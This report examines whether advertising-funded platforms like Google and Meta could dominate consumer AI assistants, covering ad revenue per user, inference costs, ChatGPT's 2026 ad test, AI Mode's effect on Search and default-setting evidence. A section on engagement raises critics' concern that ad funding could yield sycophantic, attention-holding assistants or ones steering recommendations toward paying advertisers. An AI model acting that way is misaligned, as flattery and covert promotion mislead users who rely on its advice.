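# How advertising-funded platforms could come to dominate consumer AI

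## Who pays for consumer AI, and the claim that ad platforms will win

An AI assistant is a general chatbot or agent that people use for many tasks, from answering a question to planning a trip and, more recently, buying the tickets. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta AI and Muse from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. All of them have a free version, but they are expensive to run, and the companies have not settled on who should pay.

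Ad-funded platforms and subscription-funded labs compete for consumer AI users. An ad-funded platform earns most of its revenue from advertising on services with very many users. The main examples are Google and Meta. Advertising typically brings in 80% to 90% of Google's revenue, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author. A subscription-funded lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is an AI developer that earns most of its revenue from fees paid by consumers, businesses or software developers. Some analysts think Google and Meta already have the money, audience and personal data to win most consumer use of assistants. Critics add that advertising will then push these companies to design assistants that hold users' attention.

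### Ways to pay for an answer

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on logged-in American adults who used the Free tier or the cheap Go tier. It extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after March 26. The more expensive plans stayed ad-free. These details come from *Advertising Will Change AI*, a June 2026 post by dfewer for CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. Southern (2026) reported in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* that Google runs ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational version of search.

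AI labs usually charge consumers through subscriptions, but Meta sells them too. Muse, its personal agent, launched in September 2026 with a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that the free tier would be enough for most people and that the paid plans help cover computing costs. A developer can also sell its models to other businesses, which build them into their own software. By mid-2025 Anthropic earned a lot of revenue this way and had little consumer business, according to Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*.

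Commissions are a newer idea. If an assistant can complete a purchase, the company that owns it can take a cut. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* explained that Muse pays with a card number Meta generates for each transaction. Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring revenue from commerce while keeping ads out of Muse.

That leaves cross-subsidy, which means paying for one product with the profits from another. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, recorded in January 2026, Thompson, who writes the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, found it funny that Demis Hassabis had expressed surprise at OpenAI adding ads. His reason was that Google's advertising pays for Gemini and for DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that Hassabis heads.

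The labels are therefore a poor guide to any particular product. In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT carried ads even though it was the main product of a subscription-funded lab, while Muse and the Gemini app, made by two advertising-funded companies, did not. Google is preparing to put ads in the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that DeepMind posted a job in December for an engineering director to build them. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that Google changed the job title but kept the duties after journalists asked about the listing.

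Each extra use of an assistant costs the provider more than it did for earlier web services. A social network is expensive to build, but showing one more page costs next to nothing. An assistant has to run a large model on specialised chips for every reply, and many times for a long task. Inference cost, the cost of the computing needed to answer users, therefore grows with use. In Stratechery's *Meta's AI Abundance* (October 2024), Thompson called this expense "inescapable" and thought it might permanently raise Meta's cost of doing business. Agents add to the cost, since each Muse user's agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud.

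A free assistant can thus lose more money the more people use it. Advertising has an advantage over a flat monthly fee because ad revenue can rise with use, as the cost does. Whether it rises enough depends on revenue per user, which is revenue over a stated period divided by the number of users. This figure differs greatly for daily, weekly and monthly users, so it has to be clear which are counted.

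Economists call an ad-funded business a two-sided market. It serves an audience and advertisers, and its value to each group depends on the size of the other. Newspapers and commercial television worked like this long before the web. The owner sets a price for each group and can often earn more by charging one of them nothing, because a larger group on that side brings in more money from the other. On the web, users usually pay nothing.

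Advertisers want to reach users, but many users only tolerate advertisers. When ChatGPT's ad test launched, people on the Free tier could turn ads off only by accepting fewer messages a day, and Go subscribers could not turn them off. CIPPIC's post describes the advertiser as a "second customer" and as the one with the real money.

### The five-link argument

The case for the ad platforms is a chain of five links. Its parts come mostly from Thompson and from the advertising trade press.

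1. Ads can fund a free assistant for everyone. Much of the world cannot spare $20 a month or will not spend it. Thompson argues that rich and poor users get the same Instagram because advertisers pay for both, whereas free AI products are much worse than paid ones. Anyone who believes AI improves the world should, in his view, want ads to close that gap.

2. Existing apps put the assistant in front of billions of people. Google has Search and Android phones, and Meta has its social and messaging apps. Either company can make its assistant the default, the option a user gets without choosing. Meta has placed Muse inside WhatsApp in the United States, and the Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, as Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported.

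3. Stored personal data makes the assistant more useful and harder to leave. An assistant that can search years of someone's email and photographs can answer questions that a newcomer cannot. Leaving it then carries a switching cost: whatever the user loses in time, effort or stored history by moving to a rival. Google already lets people connect Gmail, Drive and Photos to its AI search through a feature named Personal Intelligence.

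4. Conversations make ads more valuable. A search query is a few words long, while a conversation may reveal a budget, a deadline and a worry. The company can use it for a contextual ad, which it chooses from the current query or conversation, or for a profile ad, which it chooses from what it knows about the person over time. The DeepMind job listing described reading several messages together to work out what a user might buy. Google has also said that it may use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalise ads, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026).

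5. The extra revenue buys better models and more reach. Thompson wrote in 2025 that whoever owns the large group of consumers who will not pay "locks out rivals" and gains money to invest in future models. MediaPost's *OF COURSE The Future Of AI Will Be Ad-Supported*, an opinion piece from early 2026, adds a data network effect, a loop in which more use yields more data, which improves the product and attracts more use.

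The last step in the argument relies on two mechanisms, funding and user data, which need separate evidence. Investors as well as advertisers can fund better models, so ad revenue gives a platform an edge only if its rivals run short of capital. The data loop requires many users and a way to learn from them, but it doesn't require ads.

Two of the five links depend on existing apps and long-stored personal data, which Google and Meta have and OpenAI lacks. OpenAI can sell ads too, so ChatGPT could still win if advertising turns out to be the right way to pay for consumer AI. The platforms have an advantage in the fourth link because of their experience selling ads. According to Stratechery, Facebook already had 8 million advertisers in 2020, most of them small businesses buying through an automated system. Google also has many places to show ads. Thompson thinks it need never put them in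 Gemini, because it could use what it learns there to sell better ads on YouTube, while OpenAI has only ChatGPT.

The argument is also less certain than it sounds because it has five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were right would be about one in three. The conclusion could still be true if one step were wrong. For example, reach and money might be enough for Google to win even if personal data turned out to add little.

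### The further claim about engagement

A separate claim is that ad funding rewards engagement over the user's interest. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as messages sent, time spent or days returned. A company trying to increase it could build an assistant that prolongs conversations or is sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

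CIPPIC argues that a company funded by user fees has to satisfy its users just enough to keep them paying. An ad-funded company, in its view, also needs a service good enough that people stay, but its revenue grows when it improves what it offers advertisers. OpenAI has published a principle of not optimising for time spent in ChatGPT. CIPPIC objects that OpenAI wrote its principles in the present tense and made no commitment to keep them.

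Thompson, who likes ads, describes much the same mechanism as a good thing. In *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, an imaginary speech he wrote for Meta's chief executive in July 2026, better recommendations keep people entertained for longer, which lets Meta show them more ads. He was writing about feeds of posts and videos, and the mechanism may not work the same way for an assistant that people open to get something done.

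Charging a fee doesn't remove the incentive altogether either. Subscription businesses track retention, the share of users who are still using or paying after a given time, and flattery might increase that too. Either of the two claims could also be true without the other. Google could win with an assistant that carries no ads, or ChatGPT could be redesigned to hold users' attention even if Google and Meta don't win.

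### Who holds which part

Thompson has been steady on ad funding and much less steady on who wins. In October 2024 he called Meta the company best placed to gain from generative AI, mainly through better ads and feeds. By mid-2025 he thought ChatGPT had "won the consumer AI space" and wanted OpenAI to add advertising. The Zuckerberg of his July 2026 script tells investors that Meta is not out to make chatbots or to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet around September, the month Muse appeared, a one-line summary in Stratechery's *Meta* gave the company a chance to "own the consumer agentic space". (Thompson's own newsletter carries no ads and lives on subscriptions.)

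Schneier, his co-author and CIPPIC largely accept that advertising is coming, and they fear the result. Schneier and his co-author ask whether an AI agent that recommends an airline for a holiday has chosen the best one, or whether the agent's owner is paid for each mention. They think advertisers have more influence in a conversation than on a page of links, and cite a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI models as good as people at shifting attitudes and behaviour. CIPPIC expects advertising to affect how an assistant ranks and frames information and what it leaves out, where labelling ads would not help. Both arguments are based mainly on what happened to search and social media, and neither piece includes measurements of an assistant's answers before and after ads arrived.

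The clearest reason to doubt that ad platforms will win is ChatGPT, which attracted an enormous number of users although OpenAI had no phone, search engine or social network to promote it on. Rivals are also easy to try, and *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the market had begun to splinter beyond ChatGPT by July 2026. Two months later, however, MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported that many consumers were settling into routines with a preferred chatbot. Ads also reduce trust, and some ChatGPT users believed they were seeing paid placements in its answers before OpenAI had started its ad test.

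Thompson also raises the doubt that the platforms' AI products may compete with their own ad businesses. People using Meta AI are not scrolling Meta's feeds, which suit ads better, and chatbots threaten the search page where Google makes its money. He is also unsure what purpose ads would serve if agents one day research every purchase thoroughly.

### What "dominate" could mean

There are at least four ways to measure dominance, and they can give different results. Share of users is the easiest to find and perhaps the weakest measure. One person can use three assistants in a month, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and several companies can each reach most of the public. The figure also depends on whether someone who glances at an AI summary above search results counts as a user.

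Share of time is closer to what advertisers buy, but it undercounts good tools. A quick correct answer takes less time than a rambling one, and an agent that works for an hour while its user sleeps takes up none of the user's attention.

Share of revenue can mislead because it depends on how revenue is counted. If Google kept ads out of Gemini but used what it learned from Gemini to sell more expensive ads on YouTube, Gemini's own revenue would look tiny. Companies also like to quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing business, that figure is well above its actual revenue over the past twelve months.

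Control of access is the hardest to measure. It includes deciding which assistant a person encounters first, and which shops and services that assistant can reach. A phone maker might have a lot of this control even if few people use its own assistant. Outside businesses have some too. Axios reported that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

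The claim can be tested only if it specifies the companies, the measure, the place and the date. For example, it could be that in 2028 Google and Meta will together account for more than half the time American adults spend with general assistants. That prediction would be false if ChatGPT held most of that time, even if ads covered ChatGPT's costs.

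## What advertising earns per user and what free AI costs

The case for the ad platforms starts from the assumption that advertising can pay for an assistant that people use for free. For any one user, this comes down to a subtraction:

profit per free user = ad revenue per user − inference cost per user

Ad revenue depends on how many queries a person sends, what share of them show buying intent (a sign that the person may be about to spend money), how many ads the company shows with each of those, and how much it earns per ad. Inference cost is the number of queries multiplied by the cost of an average answer. Over a year, then:

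profit = q × (b × a × p − c)

Here q is the number of queries, b the share with buying intent, a the number of ads shown with each such query, p the revenue per ad and c the cost per answer.

Suppose someone sends an assistant 2,000 messages a year, or five to six a day, and 5% of them are about something to buy. If the company shows one ad with each of those 100 messages and earns 2.5 cents per ad, it makes $2.50 a year from this person. If an average answer costs 0.2 cents, the 2,000 answers cost $4, and the company loses $1.50.

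If the person sends twice as many messages of the same kind, the loss doubles to $3. The company makes money only if the average message earns more than its answer costs, and in this example the revenue from one message in twenty has to cover the cost of answering all the others.

Many Google searches earn nothing because they show no ads. They have no perceived commercial value, as AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* pointed out. This mattered little because a page of links is cheap to produce. Helping with an essay or a piece of code costs more and may be just as hard to sell ads against.

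Revenue per ad, p, can also fall when the answer is good. Search advertisers usually pay per click, so p is the chance of a click times the price per click. Сизов (2026) observed in *Здобутки штучного інтелекту Google справили песимістичне враження на експертів* that people who get a clear answer from a chatbot don't need to click on links or ads.

The formula leaves out training, staff and payments to partners, which can be large. Google's traffic acquisition costs, which include what it pays other companies to send it users, were about $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is about a fifth of Google's ad revenue for the quarter.

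### Revenue per user at Meta and ChatGPT

Meta, a mature ad business, earned about $17.75 per daily user in the third quarter of 2026, or $71 a year at that rate. This is based on revenue of $64.6 billion and about 3.64 billion daily users across its apps. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) put the revenue at $63.06 billion, possibly for advertising alone, which would make the yearly figure about $69.

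ChatGPT's ads earn far less per user. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is $2.50 per user a year if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or $3 if it has 1 billion, which is close to the number OpenAI gave in August.

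Subscriptions bring in more. In early 2026 ChatGPT had over 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, the total would be $12 billion a year, or about $13 per weekly user.

| Source of income | Yearly pace | Users counted | Per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, all revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $258 billion | 3.64 billion daily | $71 |
| ChatGPT ads, end of August 2026 | $1 billion | 1 billion weekly | $1.00 |
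| ChatGPT ads, before the holidays | $2 billion | 1.2 billion weekly (assumed) | $1.67 |
| ChatGPT ads, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 1.2 billion weekly (assumed) | $2.50 |
| ChatGPT subscriptions, early 2026 | $12 billion (at an assumed $20 a month) | 900 million weekly | $13 |

These rows are only roughly comparable because ChatGPT's counts weekly users and Meta's counts daily users. More people use a product in a week than on any one day, so counting weekly users lowers ChatGPT's revenue per user relative to Meta's. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users opened it on a given day, its ads would earn $5 per daily user, still about a fourteenth of Meta's figure.

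The figures also come from different dates, and $20 is a guess at the average subscription price, because the Go tier costs less and other plans cost more. At an average of $12 a month, subscriptions would bring in $8 per user. The ad figures also include people who saw no ads, because they had a more expensive plan or because OpenAI had not yet started selling ads in their country. ChatGPT therefore earns more than $2.50 from each person who does see ads.

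These adjustments are too small to close the gap between $71 and $2.50. But Meta earns its $71 mostly from feeds of posts and videos, where it can show one ad after another as people scroll, so the figure isn't evidence that an assistant could earn as much. Meta also has to pay for running its existing apps out of that money before it can spend any on AI.

One subscriber paying $20 a month brings OpenAI as much revenue as 96 average users do at the December ad rate. Ads could still be worthwhile, since most of those 96 people may never subscribe.

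### Ten months of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began its American ad test in February 2026. On August 31 it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ad business had reached a $1 billion run rate in less than 200 days and had tens of thousands of advertisers. The same day, it let advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa start buying ads directly through its online system. By then ChatGPT was showing ads in 89 countries. The run rate doubled in the next three months, then rose by another 50% over the holiday shopping period.

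Part of this growth came as OpenAI opened new markets, so it doesn't show how much more OpenAI was earning from each American who had seen ads since February. Cyber Monday also makes the latest figure hard to interpret. A $3 billion run rate is about $8.2 million a day, and retailers' unusually heavy spending that week could have raised it. EconoTimes cautioned that the pace might not last.

OpenAI's actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. Suppose the annual run rate climbed steadily from zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August, and then to $2 billion by late November. OpenAI would have earned about $280 million from ads by the end of August and another $350 million by late November. The last five weeks of the year at a $3 billion annual pace would add about $300 million, for a total of a little over $900 million. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about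 $35 billion for the year, so ads would account for less than 3% of it.

John Battelle, who wrote *The Search*, a book on Google's early rise, was amused by the August announcement in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026). He thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise, but he doesn't consider the two cases the same. One difference is that ChatGPT already had about 900 million weekly users when its ads began, so a billion dollars a year is only about a dollar per user.

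A few days before OpenAI's announcement, some advertising agencies also complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing performance from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Performance usually means sales or sign-ups that a company can trace to an ad. The complaints don't establish that the ads failed, because satisfied agencies had less reason to post.

Fast revenue growth doesn't prove that the ads work either. If "tens of thousands" of advertisers meant 50,000, a $1 billion run rate would average $20,000 a year from each, which many businesses could spend on a trial. Better evidence would be how many renew after comparing their sales with and without the ads. If they don't renew, p in the formula will fall once the trial budgets run out.

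### The cost of an answer

Companies seldom publish what a free user costs them, but it's easier to work out how much they can spend. Ad revenue of $2.50 per user a year covers 0.68 cents per answer for someone who sends one message a day, about 0.14 cents for someone who sends five, and about 0.03 cents for someone who sends twenty.

To compare the cost of an answer with those limits, suppose a specialised chip costs $3 an hour to run and produces 1,000 words a second in total across all its users. A 400-word answer then takes 0.4 seconds of the chip's time and costs about 0.03 cents. Many assistants can also write out long reasoning before they reply, which the user may never see. If the model first writes 4,000 words of reasoning, the cost rises to about 0.37 cents.

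These figures are made up, but they show that whether ads cover the cost depends heavily on the kind of answer. Ads would easily pay for five short replies a day, but not for five that needed long reasoning. A company can therefore limit its losses by giving free users a smaller model, shorter reasoning or fewer messages. The result, as Thompson complains, is that free AI products are much worse than paid ones.

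Better chips and software reduce the cost of running a given model. If the cost halved every year, the 0.37-cent answer in the example would fall below 0.14 cents in about a year and a half. The saving would disappear if the company gave free users a larger model, or if people started asking for help with harder tasks. Queries to Google's AI Mode are already about three times as long as ordinary searches, and roughly one in five of them includes voice, images or documents.

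Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of it on servers and networking equipment, according to Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, citing the company's quarterly filing. Dividing these sums by the number of Gemini users would not give a meaningful cost per user, because Alphabet also uses its computers to train models, run Search and serve business customers.

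Those business customers also affect what a free user costs Google. Third-quarter revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI services, doubled from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, with operating income of $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Answering free users on a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs Google little more than the electricity, but if a paying customer wants that chip, Google also loses the rent it could have charged.

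### Why a platform might accept the loss

Subsidizing a free assistant makes sense for an ad platform as long as the assistant adds enough profit elsewhere in the business to cover its own losses. The company can check this by adding the assistant's profit or loss per free user to the change in profit per user in the rest of its business.

That change can come from protecting the main business. A free assistant may keep people at Google who would otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT, and they will also search there for hotels and running shoes. The extra profit can also come from better ads elsewhere, as in Thompson's YouTube example. A person who costs $10 a year to serve and sees no ads in the assistant is still worth having if the assistant adds more than $10 a year of profit from Search or YouTube.

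Google could afford to provide free AI. Xinhua reported that Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion in the third quarter. If we again assume that each of Gemini's billion users costs $10 a year, the total would be $10 billion, or about 6% of a year's operating income at that rate. The same cost for 1 billion ChatGPT users would be more than a quarter of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue, before any other expenses.

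Alphabet's net income fell by 24% in that quarter. The breakdown in Xinhua points to losses on shareholdings as the cause, rather than the AI spending suggested by the account quoted by Slashdot. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, having gained $10.73 billion on them a year earlier, and that swing was more than twice the fall in net income. Operating income, which excludes investment gains and losses, rose by 30%.

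Businesses other than advertising also help pay for Google's AI. Advertising made up roughly 64% of Alphabet's revenue in the quarter, down from 72% a year earlier and well below the 80% to 90% that Schneier and his co-author gave as typical. Cloud produced more than a quarter of operating income.

OpenAI's subscribers and investors help pay for its free users, some of whom later subscribe. But OpenAI has no large older business that an assistant could protect, so ChatGPT has to make money more directly.

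### The effect on Google Search

An assistant can also harm the business that pays for it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in *Q4 earnings call* that Google's search revenue rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025. He reported growth of 19% in *Q1 2026 earnings call* and 17% in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Growth fell to 12% in the third quarter, although Pichai said, without giving a figure, that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

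Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that search growth was held back partly by "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". In other words, Google earns less from a query in AI Mode than from an ordinary search. Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, and Abu-Fadel both described AI Mode as one reason among others.

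Citing the quarterly filing, Rijo reported that growth in paid clicks slowed to 8% from a year earlier, compared with 11% over the first nine months of 2026, while the average price of a click rose 4% in both periods. The figures include clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so they don't measure Search alone. They still fit Schindler's explanation, since AI Mode gives people fewer ads to click on.

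Third-party tracking found ads on roughly a quarter of AI Mode results in the spring, according to Revvim's *What Google AI Mode Means for Your Branded Search Campaigns* (2026). This is a vendor's blog post, so it is weak evidence for an exact number. Сизов reported that Google had tried to add more ads to AI Mode but still showed fewer there than on its main results page.

Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, about $2.8 billion less than if it had kept growing at 17%. At their December pace, ChatGPT's ads would take nearly a year to earn that much. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the shortfall came from AI Mode.

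Schindler expects AI Mode to pay off. He said many of its queries are "upper funnel", advertising jargon for queries from people who are still working out what they want. Google could reach those people before they settle on a product. He also said most of its queries are "incremental", meaning they add to ordinary searches instead of replacing them.

Extra queries that earn little would lower Google's average revenue per query, but not its total revenue. Total revenue would fall only if AI Mode also replaced some searches that earned more. Suppose an ordinary search earns 3 cents and an AI Mode query earns 1 cent, and that of every 100 AI Mode queries, 60 are new and 40 replace ordinary searches. Google would earn $1.00 from the 100 queries but give up $1.20 from the 40 searches. It would lose 20 cents even though most of the queries are new, and it would also have to pay for 100 AI answers.

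Google can improve that result by showing more ads. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* that Google began selling AI Mode ads outside the United States in October. Google is also introducing ads that can appear later in a long conversation, starting with American users. If such changes raised revenue from 1 cent to 1.2 cents per query, Google would break even in the example, before counting computing costs.

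The example also assumes that all 40 people would otherwise have used ordinary Search, but some might have gone to ChatGPT. If 15 of them had, Google would have earned only 75 cents from the 25 who stayed, and AI Mode's $1.00 would be a gain. AI Mode can therefore make sense as a way to defend Search even if it earns less per query than the page it replaces.

It is less clear how much Google needs that defence. The UCLA Anderson Review described a study of people who took up chatbots and stopped typing their questions into Google. They still saw about as many search ads as before, because they kept using Google to search for particular websites. They saw fewer display ads, the banners and images on other companies' sites. Google sells some of those too, and the number it showed on partner sites fell 14% in the third quarter. For the people in the study, at least, Google's search ad revenue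 came from the searches that did not move to chatbots.

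## Placing an assistant inside apps people already use

A free assistant can earn money or protect another business only if people use it. Google and Meta can put theirs in front of billions of people, and the second step in the argument is that this reach will lead to regular use.

The process starts when a platform adds an assistant to something a person already opens every day, such as a search page, phone, browser or messaging app. Trying it is free and takes a few seconds. If the answer is good enough, the person may ask again the next day, and after a few weeks using the assistant can become a habit. A rival's assistant may be better, but the person has to hear about it, install it and remember to open it.

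Many people drop out along the way:

regular users = people reached × share who try it × share who keep using it

Reach is a big advantage, but a company with much less of it can still win if people want its product more. Suppose a company reaches 3 billion people, a fifth of them try its assistant, and a fifth of those keep using it. It would have 120 million regular users. A rival that reaches only 500 million people, through news coverage and word of mouth, would have 150 million if half of them tried its assistant and 60% of those stayed.

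Google doesn't have to persuade people to try AI in Search, because it shows AI Overviews to people who typed an ordinary query. The measurement firm Comscore found that these summaries appeared on 25.8% of desktop Google searches in July 2025 and 39.4% in June 2026 (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). People who read them get used to AI answers from Google, even if they never open the Gemini app.

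### Platform envelopment

Placing an assistant inside an existing app is an example of what *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) calls envelopment, in which a firm enters a new market by bundling a product with one its users already have. Newcomers usually need a much better product than the leader's, because switching is hard and many products become more valuable as more people use them. An enveloping firm can succeed with a product that is only as good as the leader's.

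Their main example is RealNetworks, which had more than 90% of the market for streaming-media software in 1998. It gave its player away and charged audio and video companies for the software that sent out the streams. Microsoft then included a player in Windows and its own streaming software in the server version of Windows, at no extra charge. Microsoft's product was not much better, but most of Real's customers already had Windows, and Real quickly lost market share.

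According to Eisenmann and colleagues, the strategy suits some pairs of products better than others. When the products work together, as Windows and a media player do, what matters most is that the same people use both. When they serve the same broad purpose in different ways, as search and assistants do, the firm also needs to save a lot of money by making both. Google can use the same data centers, web index and sales staff for each. Meta's messaging apps do something quite different from an assistant, and in their theory such unrelated products need both a large overlap in users and large savings.

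The three authors collected 42 cases and judged how each had turned out by 2010. In only four had the attacker largely or fully displaced its target. In 30 it entered the market but the target held its position, and in eight it failed or was doing badly. Google was responsible for several of the failures, including Orkut, its answer to Facebook, and Buzz, its answer to Twitter. The authors chose the cases to develop their theory, so these numbers aren't success rates. Some attackers also won later, including Google's Chrome browser, which was among the 30 and eventually overtook Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

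Bundling may do less damage to ChatGPT than it did to Real. Media companies wanted to use the software that most viewers had, so Real became less useful to them as it lost viewers. A ChatGPT user gets much the same answers even if other people switch to Gemini. Inference costs also make an assistant more expensive to bundle than Microsoft's player was.

### Paying people to use Bing

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. It pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on why people stay with Google. A browser extension recorded the searches of 2,354 participants on desktop computers. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most of their searches.

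The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so the effort of changing a setting was evidently not what kept them with Google.

They offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. Most were offered $10, and 58% of the Google users who got that offer switched. After the two weeks, the researchers asked them to choose again, without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Of those who kept it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

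The researchers offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and gave them no instructions after that. Of the Google users, 81% accepted. Among those who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

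A default therefore keeps inattentive users and also determines which product people get to know. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive. The researchers think Google's default position works mainly by preventing people from finding out what Bing is like.

When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, people noticed and disliked the lower quality, but it drove away surprisingly few of them. Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample this size, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to 9 points.

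More user data would not help Bing much either. The paper estimates that access to Google's search data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%, though it describes this part of the work as more speculative. Such a small gain is a reason to doubt the data network effect in the fifth link, at least for search.

In their other simulations, Bing's share of the two companies' desktop users would rise from 11% to 24% if people had accurate beliefs about both search engines, paid attention and could switch without effort. Most would still use Google because they prefer it. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave the average user $73 a year worse off, because many people would be using a search engine they liked less.

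The experiment has limits even as evidence about search. It left out phones, where switching may be harder, and the participants were richer and better educated than American adults in general. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, and three of the five authors had worked at its research arm.

With assistants, the default and the market leader are different products. Gemini on an Android phone is in a position like Bing's in the experiment, as a challenger that reaches people who may never have tried it. The results suggest that some of them will find it better than they expected and keep using it.

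But inattention may instead favor ChatGPT. A browser sends searches typed in the address bar to the default search engine, so someone who forgets to change the setting keeps using it. An Android phone doesn't redirect a ChatGPT user's questions to Gemini, so people who open ChatGPT out of habit will stay with it.

Being the default also can't make up for a product that does too little. Siri and Google Assistant were already on a huge number of phones when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people went to ChatGPT anyway because it could do far more.

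### User numbers in 2026

OpenAI missed its goal of 1 billion ChatGPT users by early 2026 as competition grew, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). It passed 1 billion in the summer and was citing 1.2 billion weekly users by late September. In early December it reported more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million who pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

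Companies count users in different ways, so The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compared the companies' figures with estimates from Sensor Tower, a research firm that applies one method to every app.

| Product | Users | What the figure covers | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | weekly users | December 2026 | OpenAI |
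| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | monthly users | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | monthly users | October 2026 | Google |
| Gemini app | 662 million | monthly users | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Meta AI | over 1 billion | monthly users | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | monthly users | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million | monthly users | March 2026 | SpaceX, in a stock-market filing |
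| Muse | over 10 million | accounts in the US and Canada | October 2026 | Meta |
| Meta's apps | 3.64 billion | daily users of at least one app | third quarter of 2026 | Meta |

The two companies' own figures understate ChatGPT's lead over Gemini, because OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly ones. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini around the time Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Google has not explained how it defines a monthly user, as SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) pointed out.

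OpenAI's figure may also be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. At that time, OpenAI counted users by login, or by browser cookie if they hadn't logged in, so a person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop but no account, could be counted twice. OpenAI may have changed its method since, and there is no reliable estimate of how many people the 1.2 billion represents.

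The two sources differ most on Meta AI. Sensor Tower put Meta AI's market share below 5%, according to InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). In the same data, ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users made up 46.4% of the market, which implies about 2.4 billion users across all assistants and fewer than 120 million for Meta AI. That is about an eighth of the number Meta had announced a year earlier.

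This is probably because Sensor Tower counted the separate Meta AI app and website, while Meta also counts people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. If so, most of Meta AI's users come across it in another app rather than seeking it out. That extends its reach, but a monthly count includes people who tapped the button once out of curiosity.

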